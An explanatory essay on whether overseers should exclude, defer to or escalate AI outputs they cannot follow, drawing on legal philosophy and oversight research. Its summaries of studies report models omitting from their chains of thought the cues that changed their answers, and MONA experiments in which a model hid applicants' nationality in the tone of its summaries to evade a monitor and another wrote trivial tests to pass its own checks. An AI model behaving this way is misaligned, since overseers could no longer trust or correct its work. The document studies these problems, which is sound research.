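# Exclude, Defer or Escalate: What Overseers Should Do When They Cannot Follow an AI's Reasoning

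## The overseer's problem and the three default rules

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person or body, the *overseer*, reviews an AI system's output, must accept it, refuse it or pass it to someone else, and then answers for the result. Oversight is fairly straightforward when the overseer can check the work. But AI systems now do a good deal of analysis that their users could neither do nor check, and the users still have to decide whether to act on it.

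In a hypothetical case, a hospital manager must approve or refuse a change to the protocol for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital's AI system has analyzed several years of patient records and proposes that doctors start with a different antibiotic in one group of patients. The proposal fits in a sentence, but the statistical analysis behind it takes up forty pages, with survival models, corrections for missing records, and adjustments for the fact that doctors treat sicker patients sooner. The manager ran wards for twenty years but has no statistical training. The analysis looks competent to the manager, but it would look just as competent if it contained a mistake that invalidated the proposal.

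*Following* reasoning here means understanding each step well enough to notice if it were wrong. The manager could explain roughly what each page is for and still not follow the analysis. A *default rule* determines what the overseer does when they cannot follow the reasoning and nothing else decides the case. But if the proposal contained ten times the usual maximum dose, the manager would refuse it for that reason and would not need a default rule.

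### Why an overseer may be unable to follow

The manager may lack expertise. A medical statistician could read the adjustment for sicker patients and judge it fairly quickly. *Legibility*, meaning how easily a given reader can follow and check reasoning, depends on the reader as much as on the text, and some researchers now measure it that way. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test that gives weaker models the opening part of another model's reasoning and measures how much it helps them. Across 84,396 pieces of reasoning from 12 models, the leading open models did relatively poorly. A model can evidently be good at solving problems without leaving working that a weaker reader can use.

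The analysis may also be too long. If the manager hires the statistician, who needs fifteen minutes to check a page properly, one proposal will take ten hours, and the system may produce another tomorrow. Many current models add to the load by writing out a *chain of thought*, the working that comes before the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found that a small model in its "thinking" mode wrote hundreds of steps per maths problem, sometimes more than a thousand. They excluded responses of over 600 steps, about a fifth of the total, because analysing them would have taken too much computation. People who approve new models face the same difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's strongest models, is more than 71 pages long, and nearly thirty of those pages concern how well anyone can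 monitor the model.

A hospital can buy expertise and time, but neither is enough if the text is unreadable, or if it reads well but does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers call the second kind of reasoning *unfaithful*, and they often test for it by planting hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 freely downloadable reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added cues towards a particular answer, such as a visual pattern or a piece of metadata. When a cue changed the answer, Young checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. Even with the best model, then, the chain of thought left out a cue that had changed the answer in about one such case in ten. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates almost 13 points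 apart.

Readers can also misjudge which steps in readable working mattered. Du and colleagues restarted a model 50 times from each point in its working and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two self-checking steps read almost alike, but one had no effect while the other raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. The researchers then trained AI judges to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. The judges reached about half of the attainable score on responses with wrong answers, but only 10–20% on responses with right answers. These were AI judges reading a small model's maths, so the figures do not apply directly to a manager reading about sepsis. They are still evidence against checking only the pages that look important.

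Unreadable text has a different origin. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct final answers, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved that this training sets no upper limit on how far a model's output may drift from human language, whereas training on worked examples does. Because the reward depends only on the answer, the model may write anything in its working as long as the answer is right. Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school maths problems and tested whether other models could guess the answer from part of the working. For two of them, working learned through rewards was harder to use than working learned from examples. The third showed practically no difference, but it could already solve many of the problems and mostly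 had to learn to stop after answering. This fits the hypothesis that drift occurs when tasks are new to the model, though three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence.

Sullivan and Koller have a further theorem, that any cap on drift also caps the reward a model can earn, and it sounds worse than it is. They define drift as

LD(π) = E[ D_KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ],

the average divergence between human language P and the model π, taken over the working z and the answer y together, for a prompt x. On this definition a model that grows more certain of the right answer counts as drifting even if its working stays perfectly plain. The two researchers acknowledge this, and they do not estimate how much drift practical training requires.

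OpenAI researchers also conclude, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. They found that better base models and some changes of architecture improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they do write. They call their measures of both abilities imperfect. The Information had already reported, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, that a technique that improved Astra's performance also makes it reveal less of its "thinking", and Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, described the dispute among safety researchers that followed. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended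 investing in monitoring chains of thought alongside other methods, although they judged that it lets some misbehaviour through, as every known method of oversight does.

### Exclude, defer, escalate

To *exclude* is to give the AI's output no weight and decide without it. The manager puts the forty pages aside and the hospital goes on treating sepsis as before. Excluding the AI leaves the decision to another procedure, which has errors of its own. The existing protocol may have come from a committee that met six years ago with poorer data, and some patients die under it. If the AI's proposal was right, refusing it was a *false rejection*. Such mistakes are hard to see afterwards because no one records which patients a refused change would have saved.

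To *defer* is to act on the AI's output without checking its reasoning. If the overseer defers, the new antibiotic goes into the protocol on Monday. If the analysis was wrong, the overseer has made a *false acceptance*, which means acting on a wrong output. The harm then repeats with each patient until somebody notices.

An overseer can defer without being credulous. The usual ground for deferring is a *track record*, meaning measured accuracy on past cases with known answers, including formal validation studies. If the hospital had tested forty earlier proposals from the same system and thirty-eight had held up, the manager would have some evidence about the forty-first, even without being able to follow it. Deferring as a rule also differs from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite reason to doubt it, which affects people who believe they are checking that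 advice. A manager who defers as a rule can state the rule, defend it and withdraw it if the record worsens.

To *escalate* is to hold the decision and send the question to an expert, a panel, an opposing AI or a mechanical check. Here the manager sends the forty pages to a university statistician. A mechanical check would need a *certificate*, which is a proof or record that a simple, trusted procedure can check without anyone understanding the reasoning. Some mathematical proofs come in that form, but a sepsis analysis mostly cannot, although rerunning the code on the same records would catch some errors.

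The old protocol stays in force while the statistician reads, so escalation starts out as a temporary exclusion and has the same disadvantages for as long as the wait lasts. The manager also still has to rely on others. The statistician's verdict may come with five more pages that the manager cannot follow, and the manager will probably act on it because of who wrote it.

Here, the person defers to the machine. Machine-learning papers on "learning to defer" use the word the other way round, to describe a model that learns to recognise cases it should hand to a human.

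### Where the choice arises

The hospital case is an example of using advice at work. Much of the medical evidence on such advice concerns *clinical decision support*, software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. The manager's decision is broader because it covers every patient under the protocol. Overseers also face the choice when they label a model's outputs for training, approve a model for release, or rule on evidence in court.

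| Situation | Overseer | Exclude | Defer | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling outputs in training | A person who rates a model's answers | Leave the answer out of the training data | Rate it as correct | Send it to a specialist |
| Approving a model for release | A developer's review board | Keep the older model in service | Accept an AI's safety analysis unchecked | Commission outside testers |
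| Using advice at work | The hospital manager | Keep the old protocol | Adopt the change | Ask a statistician |
| Admitting evidence in court | A judge | Keep the evidence out | Let it in unexamined | Appoint an independent expert |

The fit is loosest in court, where the judge's role, which lawyers call *gatekeeping*, is to decide whether a trial may consider expert or machine evidence. A judge who admits evidence has not yet acted on it, and a jury may still disbelieve it. In training, by contrast, a rater's label shapes how the model answers later questions, so a mistake can spread well beyond the answer being rated. Release decisions already involve some escalation. The Astra system card has sections on outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

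The research field behind the training case is *scalable oversight*, which studies how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor could not do or check unaided. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe its common framing in *Confirmation bias*. A weak but trusted judge, who may be a person or a smaller AI, tries to get useful work out of a powerful model that the judge has no reason to trust.

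In *debate*, one proposed method, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a less able judge decides between them. The method works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge than false ones. In the hospital, a second AI would challenge the forty pages and the first would defend them, ideally until they had narrowed the dispute to a question the manager could settle, such as whether the records include patients who died in the ambulance.

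*Consultancy* is the usual comparison. One AI argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Experimenters commonly assign the consultant the right answer half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50%. This is convenient for an experiment, but in most workplaces people consult a system because it is usually right. In a variant called *open consultancy*, the AI picks its own side, which is closer to the manager's position. Recchia and colleagues also want researchers to test whether oversight methods outperform deference to the model. The same test is reasonable for escalation in general, which takes time and money that deferring does not.

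### What Article 14 leaves open

A law can regulate oversight in some detail without choosing a default. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets out the human oversight that systems classed as high-risk must allow, but it does not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards. Under the amended *Article 113*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the rules that include Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the same dates.

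The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires providers to supply a high-risk system in such a way that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the tools available. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. The article contains no instruction for an overseer who tries to interpret the output and fails. Such an overseer may exclude the output by disregarding it, but does not have to. The article does not forbid acting on the output anyway, and outside one special case it does not require anyone to seek a second opinion.

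An overseer can also interpret an output correctly without following the reasoning behind it. The manager understands at first reading that the sepsis proposal is to start a particular antibiotic. The difficulty is judging whether the advice is good, and a system could meet the interpretation requirement without making that any easier. Article 14 also calls for overseers to be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. That would help the manager judge when the system tends to fail, which is useful for choosing a default, but the manager would still have to choose one.

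Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is a special case. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law therefore requires escalation to people who can plausibly answer the question, since comparing two faces doesn't require understanding the software. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

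## The case for excluding what cannot be followed

Serious arguments support setting aside an analysis that an overseer cannot follow, even though doing so may look timid. They come from legal philosophy, an essay on pseudohistory, the law of evidence and research on training AI, and each has a different weak point.

### Legitimacy

The legal philosopher Scott Brewer made the first argument in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), which concerns trials where scientists contradict each other. For example, one toxicologist might tell the jury that a chemical caused the plaintiff's illness and another might say it did not, when no juror has studied toxicology.

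Brewer examined the ways a juror might choose between experts. Judging the science directly takes training that the juror lacks. The juror can use general rules of sound reasoning to catch an expert who contradicts himself, but competent experts seldom do. That leaves manner and credentials, but lawyers can coach a witness to sound confident, and the experts' credentials are often equally strong. Where the credentials differ, the juror would need to know some toxicology to tell which of them matter.

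Brewer holds that a decision binding other people must rest on justified beliefs about the facts, a requirement he called *intellectual due process*. In his view, picking an expert by credentials or manner does not produce a justified belief, so a court that chooses this way decides illegitimately even if it happens to pick the right expert. The requirement carries over to the hospital fairly easily, since the patients under a sepsis protocol never agreed to it and mostly don't know it exists. A manager who adopts the new antibiotic because the report looks professional is in the juror's position, but has no second expert to raise a doubt.

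But people act every day on expertise they cannot follow. The manager boards aircraft and takes blood-pressure tablets. Brewer can answer that those choices bind nobody else. The hospital's existing protocol does bind others, however, and it came from a committee whose statistics the manager could not have followed either. If acting on such expertise is illegitimate, so is keeping the old protocol, and the argument is no reason to prefer it.

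Brewer's remedy was to give legal authority and scientific competence to the same person, for instance by using judges or jurors with scientific training. Beecher-Monas (2000), in *The Heuristics of Intellectual Due Process*, argued that many judges ignore the scientific part of gatekeeping, and offered them a primer. Neither wanted courts to do without science. The legitimacy argument therefore favours escalation when an overseer can find a competent person to ask. It supports exclusion when no such person is available and the overseer can judge the output only by its appearance. Brewer's argument has much less force against relying on a measured track record, which is a better basis for trust than a diploma or a confident manner.

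### Persuasion

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, first posted in 2013, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2019) bases his argument on his own gullibility. When he was young, a book by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky convinced him. Then the rebuttals convinced him, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Each had a case that seemed practically proven, but the cases could not all be true, since one traced the story of Noah's flood to the sinking of Atlantis and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that in ancient history his feeling of being convinced was worthless as evidence.

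The reasoning follows Bayes' rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

odds(true | convinced) = odds(true) × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

Suppose that 30% of the hospital system's proposals are sound. If sound and unsound analyses convince the manager equally often, the fraction on the right equals one, and the chance that this proposal is sound is still 30% after the manager has read forty pages. If sound analyses convince the manager 90% of the time and unsound ones 60%, then the manager's being convinced is some evidence, but it raises the chance only to about 39%, which is hardly enough to justify changing a protocol.

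The argument therefore assumes that overseers outside their own field find false reasoning about as convincing as true reasoning. Alexander's experience with the cranks suggests a way to check this. The manager could ask the same system, in a fresh session, for forty pages in favour of the old antibiotic. If those are just as convincing, the manager's reaction to the first forty was very weak evidence that their reasoning was correct. The assumption is probably more plausible for AI than for books about Atlantis, because a language model can write a fluent case for almost anything in minutes, and training on human ratings can make it more persuasive without making it more accurate.

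However, Alexander still has a view of the Bronze Age, because he accepts what professors of archaeology say. His rule is to ignore arguments he cannot judge, which still lets him trust a source. An overseer could likewise ignore the forty pages but treat the fact that this particular system made the proposal as evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the system has been right before. The persuasion argument justifies complete exclusion only if the overseer has no idea how often that is.

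The rule also throws away true and valuable results along with the false ones. In the example, the manager would reject all of the sound 30%. Alexander concedes this. He thinks that people who never learned this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong. He also limits the rule to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reason in most other cases.

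He replies that exclusion need not be permanent. He once heard someone complain that doctors ignore the most exciting new studies and, moments later, that 50% to 90% of medical studies are wrong. He thinks doctors are right to ignore the new studies, because other people will repeat the work, pool the results and publish guidance. A true result that a doctor excludes this year can come back later with better support. But this works only if somebody tests the result. No one will run a meta-analysis of a proposal that one hospital's AI made about that hospital's own patients, so in the manager's case a wrongly rejected proposal may well stay rejected.

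### Transparency as a condition of use

In the law of evidence, the case for exclusion is more about the method behind an output than about the reader's gullibility. In *Machines Like Me*, Jurs and DeVito (2024) proposed that US courts admit AI evidence only if its method is transparent, because a judge cannot assess a method without understanding how it works. They also wanted judges to warn jurors that such evidence is only one part of the case, because they feared jurors would treat advanced computing as infallible.

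DeVito and Jurs (2025), in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers*, turned this into a three-tier scheme. They call a system *transparent* if it is open enough for others to review, and *explainable* if a court can learn enough to understand how its inputs lead to its outputs. Laboratory instruments such as the mass spectrometer, which identifies a substance from the weights of its fragments, are both and raise no special difficulty. Proprietary programs that separate DNA from several people could be both, so courts should admit their results only after the owner hands over the code and data. DeVito and Jurs place neural networks whose workings nobody can decipher, including ChatGPT, in the last tier, which they say courts should exclude.

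The argument starts from judges' duty under the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision (1993) to assess an expert's method and not just the conclusions. Its other main premise is that accuracy scores do not reveal the method. DeVito and Jurs imagine a witness who identifies a drug by "science magic" and says it was right in 98% of tests. The judge could not tell from that score why the method works or when it would stop working.

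One of their two real examples is Clever Hans, a horse famous in Germany around 1900, who tapped out the answers to sums and was right about 90% of the time. A careful experiment showed that he was reading the questioner's body language to know when to stop. The other is an image classifier that seemed good at telling huskies from wolves but was really detecting snow in the background. A system like that fails when someone photographs the animals in different weather.

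Both examples support a weaker conclusion than the one DeVito and Jurs draw. Scientists exposed Hans with a better test, without looking inside his head, and photographs without snow would have exposed the classifier. The classifier's fault was also deliberate. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who ran the husky study in 2016, built it badly to see whether people would notice, and used a tool for explaining classifiers to reveal the fault. (In that study the snow was behind the wolves.) DeVito and Jurs can reply that a tester has to think of varying the snow, and that someone who knows the classifier's method knows what to vary. That is a good reason to prefer transparent systems, but it does not support their claim that the reliability of an opaque one is "impossible" to assess.

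The obvious difficulty for any such rule is that human experts cannot fully explain their judgements either. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before being able to say which signs showed it. Roth (2017), in *Machine Testimony*, sets human and machine causes of inarticulateness and analytical error side by side. DeVito and Jurs respond to the difficulty by applying the same standard to humans and machines. They describe a human expert who cannot name the steps or the main factors behind his opinion and says only that he has never been found wrong. They say that any judge applying the usual standards would exclude him.

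*Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal rule for machine evidence, addresses the related claim that machines may be less biased than human experts. It argues that this claim misses the purpose of a trial, in which jurors have to evaluate the reliability of what they hear. That argument works if questioning an expert really does help jurors evaluate reliability. But an expert's account of their own reasoning may be a story made up afterwards, much like the chains of thought that left out the cue behind the answer. Scale is probably the better reason for treating machines more strictly, because a fault in widely used software recurs wherever the software runs, while one nurse's blind spot affects only that nurse's patients.

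The proposal also requires less personal understanding from the judge than it first seems to. Under DeVito and Jurs's scheme, a defendant who needs help examining a DNA program's code would get an expert, at public expense if necessary, so the judge would not have to follow the code alone. For proprietary software, the scheme therefore amounts to disclosure and escalation, with exclusion if the owner refuses to disclose the code. The scheme excludes only undecipherable systems from the start. Even for those, DeVito and Jurs describe what holds "at present", so better tools for explaining neural networks could move a system up a tier.

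### Safety

In training, an overseer can apply exclusion before a finished answer exists. A system trained through rewards may engage in *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Developers usually respond by noticing the bad behaviour and changing how it is scored, but this fails if nobody can tell that the behaviour is bad.

One response is *process-based supervision*, in which the overseer scores the steps of the work as well as the result. That alone does not solve the problem, because training usually still adds up the rewards over the whole task and credits early steps for a good final score, however it was achieved. The system learns a process that looks right and also earns a good final score, possibly by a trick.

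Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed how the credit flows. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and training goes as follows:

1. The system takes one step, such as writing a summary.
2. The overseer scores the step by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
3. Training adjusts the system's behaviour at that step using only this score and any immediate reward. Nothing that happens later changes the credit.
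4. The system takes its next step, and training treats it in the same way.

In symbols, with *s* for the situation, *a* for the step taken in it and *r* for reward, the two methods choose a step to maximise different sums:

ordinary training: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

MONA: rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here γ sets how much later rewards count, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The system may still learn long plans, but only because the overseer could see what each step would lead to. A step whose only benefit is to set up something the overseer does not foresee earns no extra reward.

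The safety argument is that training produces what it rewards, and that an overseer who cannot tell a brilliant plan from a harmful one should not reward either. One of the Google DeepMind team's experiments shows how this works. They generated fictional applications for a $5,000 loan in which the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The sign of the applicant's cash flow agreed with the correct decision in 70% of cases. A language model first summarised the application, and a second model penalised any reference to nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected the applicant from its own summary, for a reward of +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. A model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

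Under ordinary training the model scored above 0.4, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher whose income barely exceeded expenses as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio", and an otherwise identical English teacher as having "very little disposable income". When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored roughly 0.4, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

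The monitor itself contributed little. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and got much the same results. So the experiment mainly tests the effect of cutting off later rewards. Another variation shows why approval has to come before the outcome. The team passed each summary to a fixed copy of the model and used the resulting loan decision as the approval score. The hidden nationality signal came back, because the system could again be rewarded for a trick that no overseer had understood.

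MONA still depends on the overseer's judgement of each step, and a reader may feel able to follow reasoning that is wrong. Du and colleagues give a small example, in which several self-checks looked similar but only one affected the answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does nothing about tricks that fit into a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, and that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives approval. They reply that a trick within one step is usually easier to catch than one spread over several. They advise developers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and to add other methods of oversight. This reply is practical and reasonable, but it depends on choosing the right step size, and an overseer who overestimates their own understanding will choose steps that are too large.

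A better predictor does not necessarily help. The team describe an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well the system will do. The traders might notice the hidden nationality signal, realise it will raise the score, and bet accordingly. The overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed.

MONA also discards good results that nobody understands. In 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn under MONA. However, they do not think MONA limits a system to what its overseer could do, because recognising a good step is easier than thinking of one. They prove that if the approval score equals the result an expert would achieve by taking over after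 each step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. The proof assumes perfect training and perfectly accurate scores, which no real overseer provides.

Whether the loss matters depends on how well the score measures what developers want. In Go it does so exactly, because the goal is to win. In another of the team's experiments, a model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned a lower score in training but did better on tests that the researchers had held back, so the extra training score that MONA gave up here was worthless. In January 2025 the team still advised against using MONA on the systems of the time,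 which they considered too weak to justify its drawbacks.

### Where the case is strongest

Exclusion is most defensible when the overseer has only the reasoning to go on. This happens when a new system has no track record on the kind of case being decided, or when a system's record comes from a score it could have gamed. The case for exclusion is stronger still if the overseer has tried something like Alexander's check and found the opposite conclusion equally convincing, and if no competent reader can review the work before the decision is due.

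The overseer also needs something acceptable to fall back on. A rater who labels training data usually has this, since leaving out one answer among thousands does almost no harm, but the hospital manager may not. If the old sepsis protocol works tolerably and the system arrived last month, the manager should leave the forty pages aside. If patients are dying under the old protocol and thirty-eight of the system's forty earlier proposals held up under testing, giving the forty-first no weight is much harder to justify.

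## The case for deferring to a system with a proven record

A manager who knows that thirty-eight of the system's forty earlier proposals held up has a reason to adopt the forty-first. That reason can seem second-rate because it concerns the system, not sepsis. Some philosophers have argued that people could know very little without such reasons.

### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, asked whether a layperson can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. In one of his examples, a cancer researcher says that laetrile, a supposed cancer cure, does not work. The listener has not read the studies, may be unable to judge them, and has evidence only that the researcher knows the field. Hardwig held that this can be enough for rational belief. Otherwise, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society discovered more,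 because each person could check a smaller share of what was known.

Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig described a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors. The team needed about 50 person-years to make the equipment and perhaps another 50 to collect the data, from which they isolated 47 events. Many authors on such a project will not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number.

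Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A layperson may raise objections but has to let the expert judge them, unless the layperson has reason to suspect that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among experts, who can test a biased colleague's arguments and will discover the bias.

An AI whose reasoning nobody follows has no such colleagues. On Hardwig's account, a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. The manager's chain ends with test results, so the manager has to rely on them more than someone trusting a doctor would.

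### What a novice can go on

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought Hardwig made trust in experts sound blinder than it has to be. He imagined a novice choosing between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. Some of this evidence is worth much less when the expert is an AI.

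A novice can seldom judge an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman considered this a modest sign of greater expertise, and trusted quick, polished replies much less. A language model can reply quickly and smoothly on almost any subject, so its arguments give a novice little evidence of expertise unless an equally able opponent is arguing back.

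Agreement from other experts helps only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule. For a claim H, let X and Y stand for two experts' believing it:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The last fraction is what Y's agreement adds. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the fraction equals one and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true of a guru's followers, however many there are. Copies of one AI model add little more, and models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If a second model endorsed 90% of the first model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, its agreement would multiply the odds that the first was right by only 1.5. An overseer would also need cases with known answers to measure those percentages.

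Goldman treated credentials as another form of agreement, because an institution certifies people who have mastered what its own experts consider fundamental. A medical degree is informative partly because someone who can pass the exams can usually do related things that the exams don't test. That inference is riskier for an AI, which may pass the exams and then fail at something any junior doctor can do. An outside appraisal is still useful if the appraisers tested the system on the kind of work it will do.

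Overseers who cannot follow an AI's reasoning can also still consider evidence about interests, but most of it concerns the developer. Goldman cited a comparison of published analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies paid for. The developer of the hospital's AI earns fees from it and may have chosen the forty test cases.

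Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. He argued that novices can check many answers, even in a subject they do not know, because the answers become obvious later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can look up and see. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts after a repair. When an expert repeatedly picks the right answer from thousands of possibilities, luck is an unlikely explanation.

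A hospital can run thousands of old cases through an AI system and count the errors. A juror can't test an expert witness this way, so evidence of reliability can be better for machines than for people. Overseers can also use this evidence without knowing how the system works, just as courts can rely on a drug-detection dog's training and test results without knowing how it smells the drug.

### Replacing one's own judgement

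Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski drew a stronger conclusion from track records. They argued that if an authority reliably does better than its user, the user should let the authority's verdict replace their own reasons, because a compromise between the two would bring back some of the user's errors. Philosophers call this view *preemptionism*. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument and applies it to AI.

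Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right, while the overseer alone would get 600 right. The overseer sets the AI's answer aside in 200 cases and decides those alone. If the choice of cases has nothing to do with where the AI goes wrong, the AI would have been right in 180 of them and the overseer is right in 120. The total falls from 900 to 840. More generally, if the overseer takes over a fraction *f* of the cases,

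accuracy = 0.9(1 − f) + 0.6f = 0.9 − 0.3f

so every case the overseer takes over lowers expected accuracy. To come out ahead with 200 overrides, an overseer who is right 60% of the time in those cases would have to include more than 80 of the AI's 100 errors among them. With only 20 overrides, more than 8 would be enough. A few well-aimed overrides can therefore help, but the overseer needs some way of aiming them.

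The overseer's opinion is still some evidence, since it is right more often than not. If the overseer and the AI make their mistakes independently, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct, the AI is right about 93% of the time when they agree and about 86% when they disagree. The overseer should therefore be less confident after a disagreement, but should still go with the AI. To justify an override, the overseer's independent evidence would have to be more than nine times as likely if the AI is wrong as if it is right. An opinion that is right 60% of the time is only 1.5 times as likely.

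### Accuracy or explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made the medical version of this argument in 2019. He pointed out that doctors cannot always explain why their treatments work, though people who object to opaque systems often assume they can. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and it remained uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but a series of trials refuted the theory. In another trial, high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were expected to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took them developed it more often.

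In London's view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain may harm patients for the sake of a wrong explanation. One reply is that patients depend on the doctor and the system together, and a doctor may make better use of a system that gives reasons. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* similarly claims that even approximate explanations, produced after the fact, can make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team. This is a good reason to measure the team's accuracy, as some clinical trials of AI advice do, but the choice of system should still depend on accuracy.

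The hardest case for London was a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their risk of dying. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replied that the network's prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs that care. He wanted hospitals to use such systems only for the exact task they had been tested on.

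London's reply is sound, but an accuracy score alone would not have warned a hospital about the danger. The reply also limits what the sepsis system's record can show. Because the proposal is about what would happen if doctors changed the antibiotic, a record of earlier treatment changes that worked would support it, but a long record of correctly predicting which patients die would not.

In their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig ask whether a reader would trust an aircraft that has never flown but comes with a detailed explanation of why it is safe, or one with a history of safe flights but no such explanation. In the AI Podcast interview *Peter Norvig*, Norvig said he prefers to talk about trust, validation and verification, not just explainability. Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports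 that he also doubts people's explanations, because people may decide first and construct their reasons afterwards.

Most people would probably board the second aircraft, but their choice should depend on how many times it has flown. A hundred flights without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of almost 3% per flight, which no airline would accept. Engineers can rule out such a high rate much sooner if they also understand the wings and the fuel system. The example is a good argument against relying on explanation alone, but it gives weaker support for relying on a short record.

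### Deferring with exceptions

Lange rejects full replacement for three reasons. First, an authority that is better than its user overall can still lack something the user knows, and a long run of successes encourages the user to assume that the system has already considered it. Second, dependence can become entrenched, because people who get most of their information through AI have little left to check it against. Lange adds that an AI shows fewer signs of trouble, such as hesitation or incoherence, than a human expert does. Third, a doctor who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict has no medical reasons left for the decision.

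The objection about missing knowledge is the most serious for a manager who mainly wants fewer patients to die, because it concerns cases in which deferring leads to a wrong answer. Entrenchment causes harm later, when a system has deteriorated and nobody notices. The loss of reasons probably matters least to the patient, though that may change when the system fails and a doctor has to take over.

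Under Lange's alternative, the user still defers by default, but treats the output as a weighty addition to their own reasons and withholds or reconsiders deference in four cases:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

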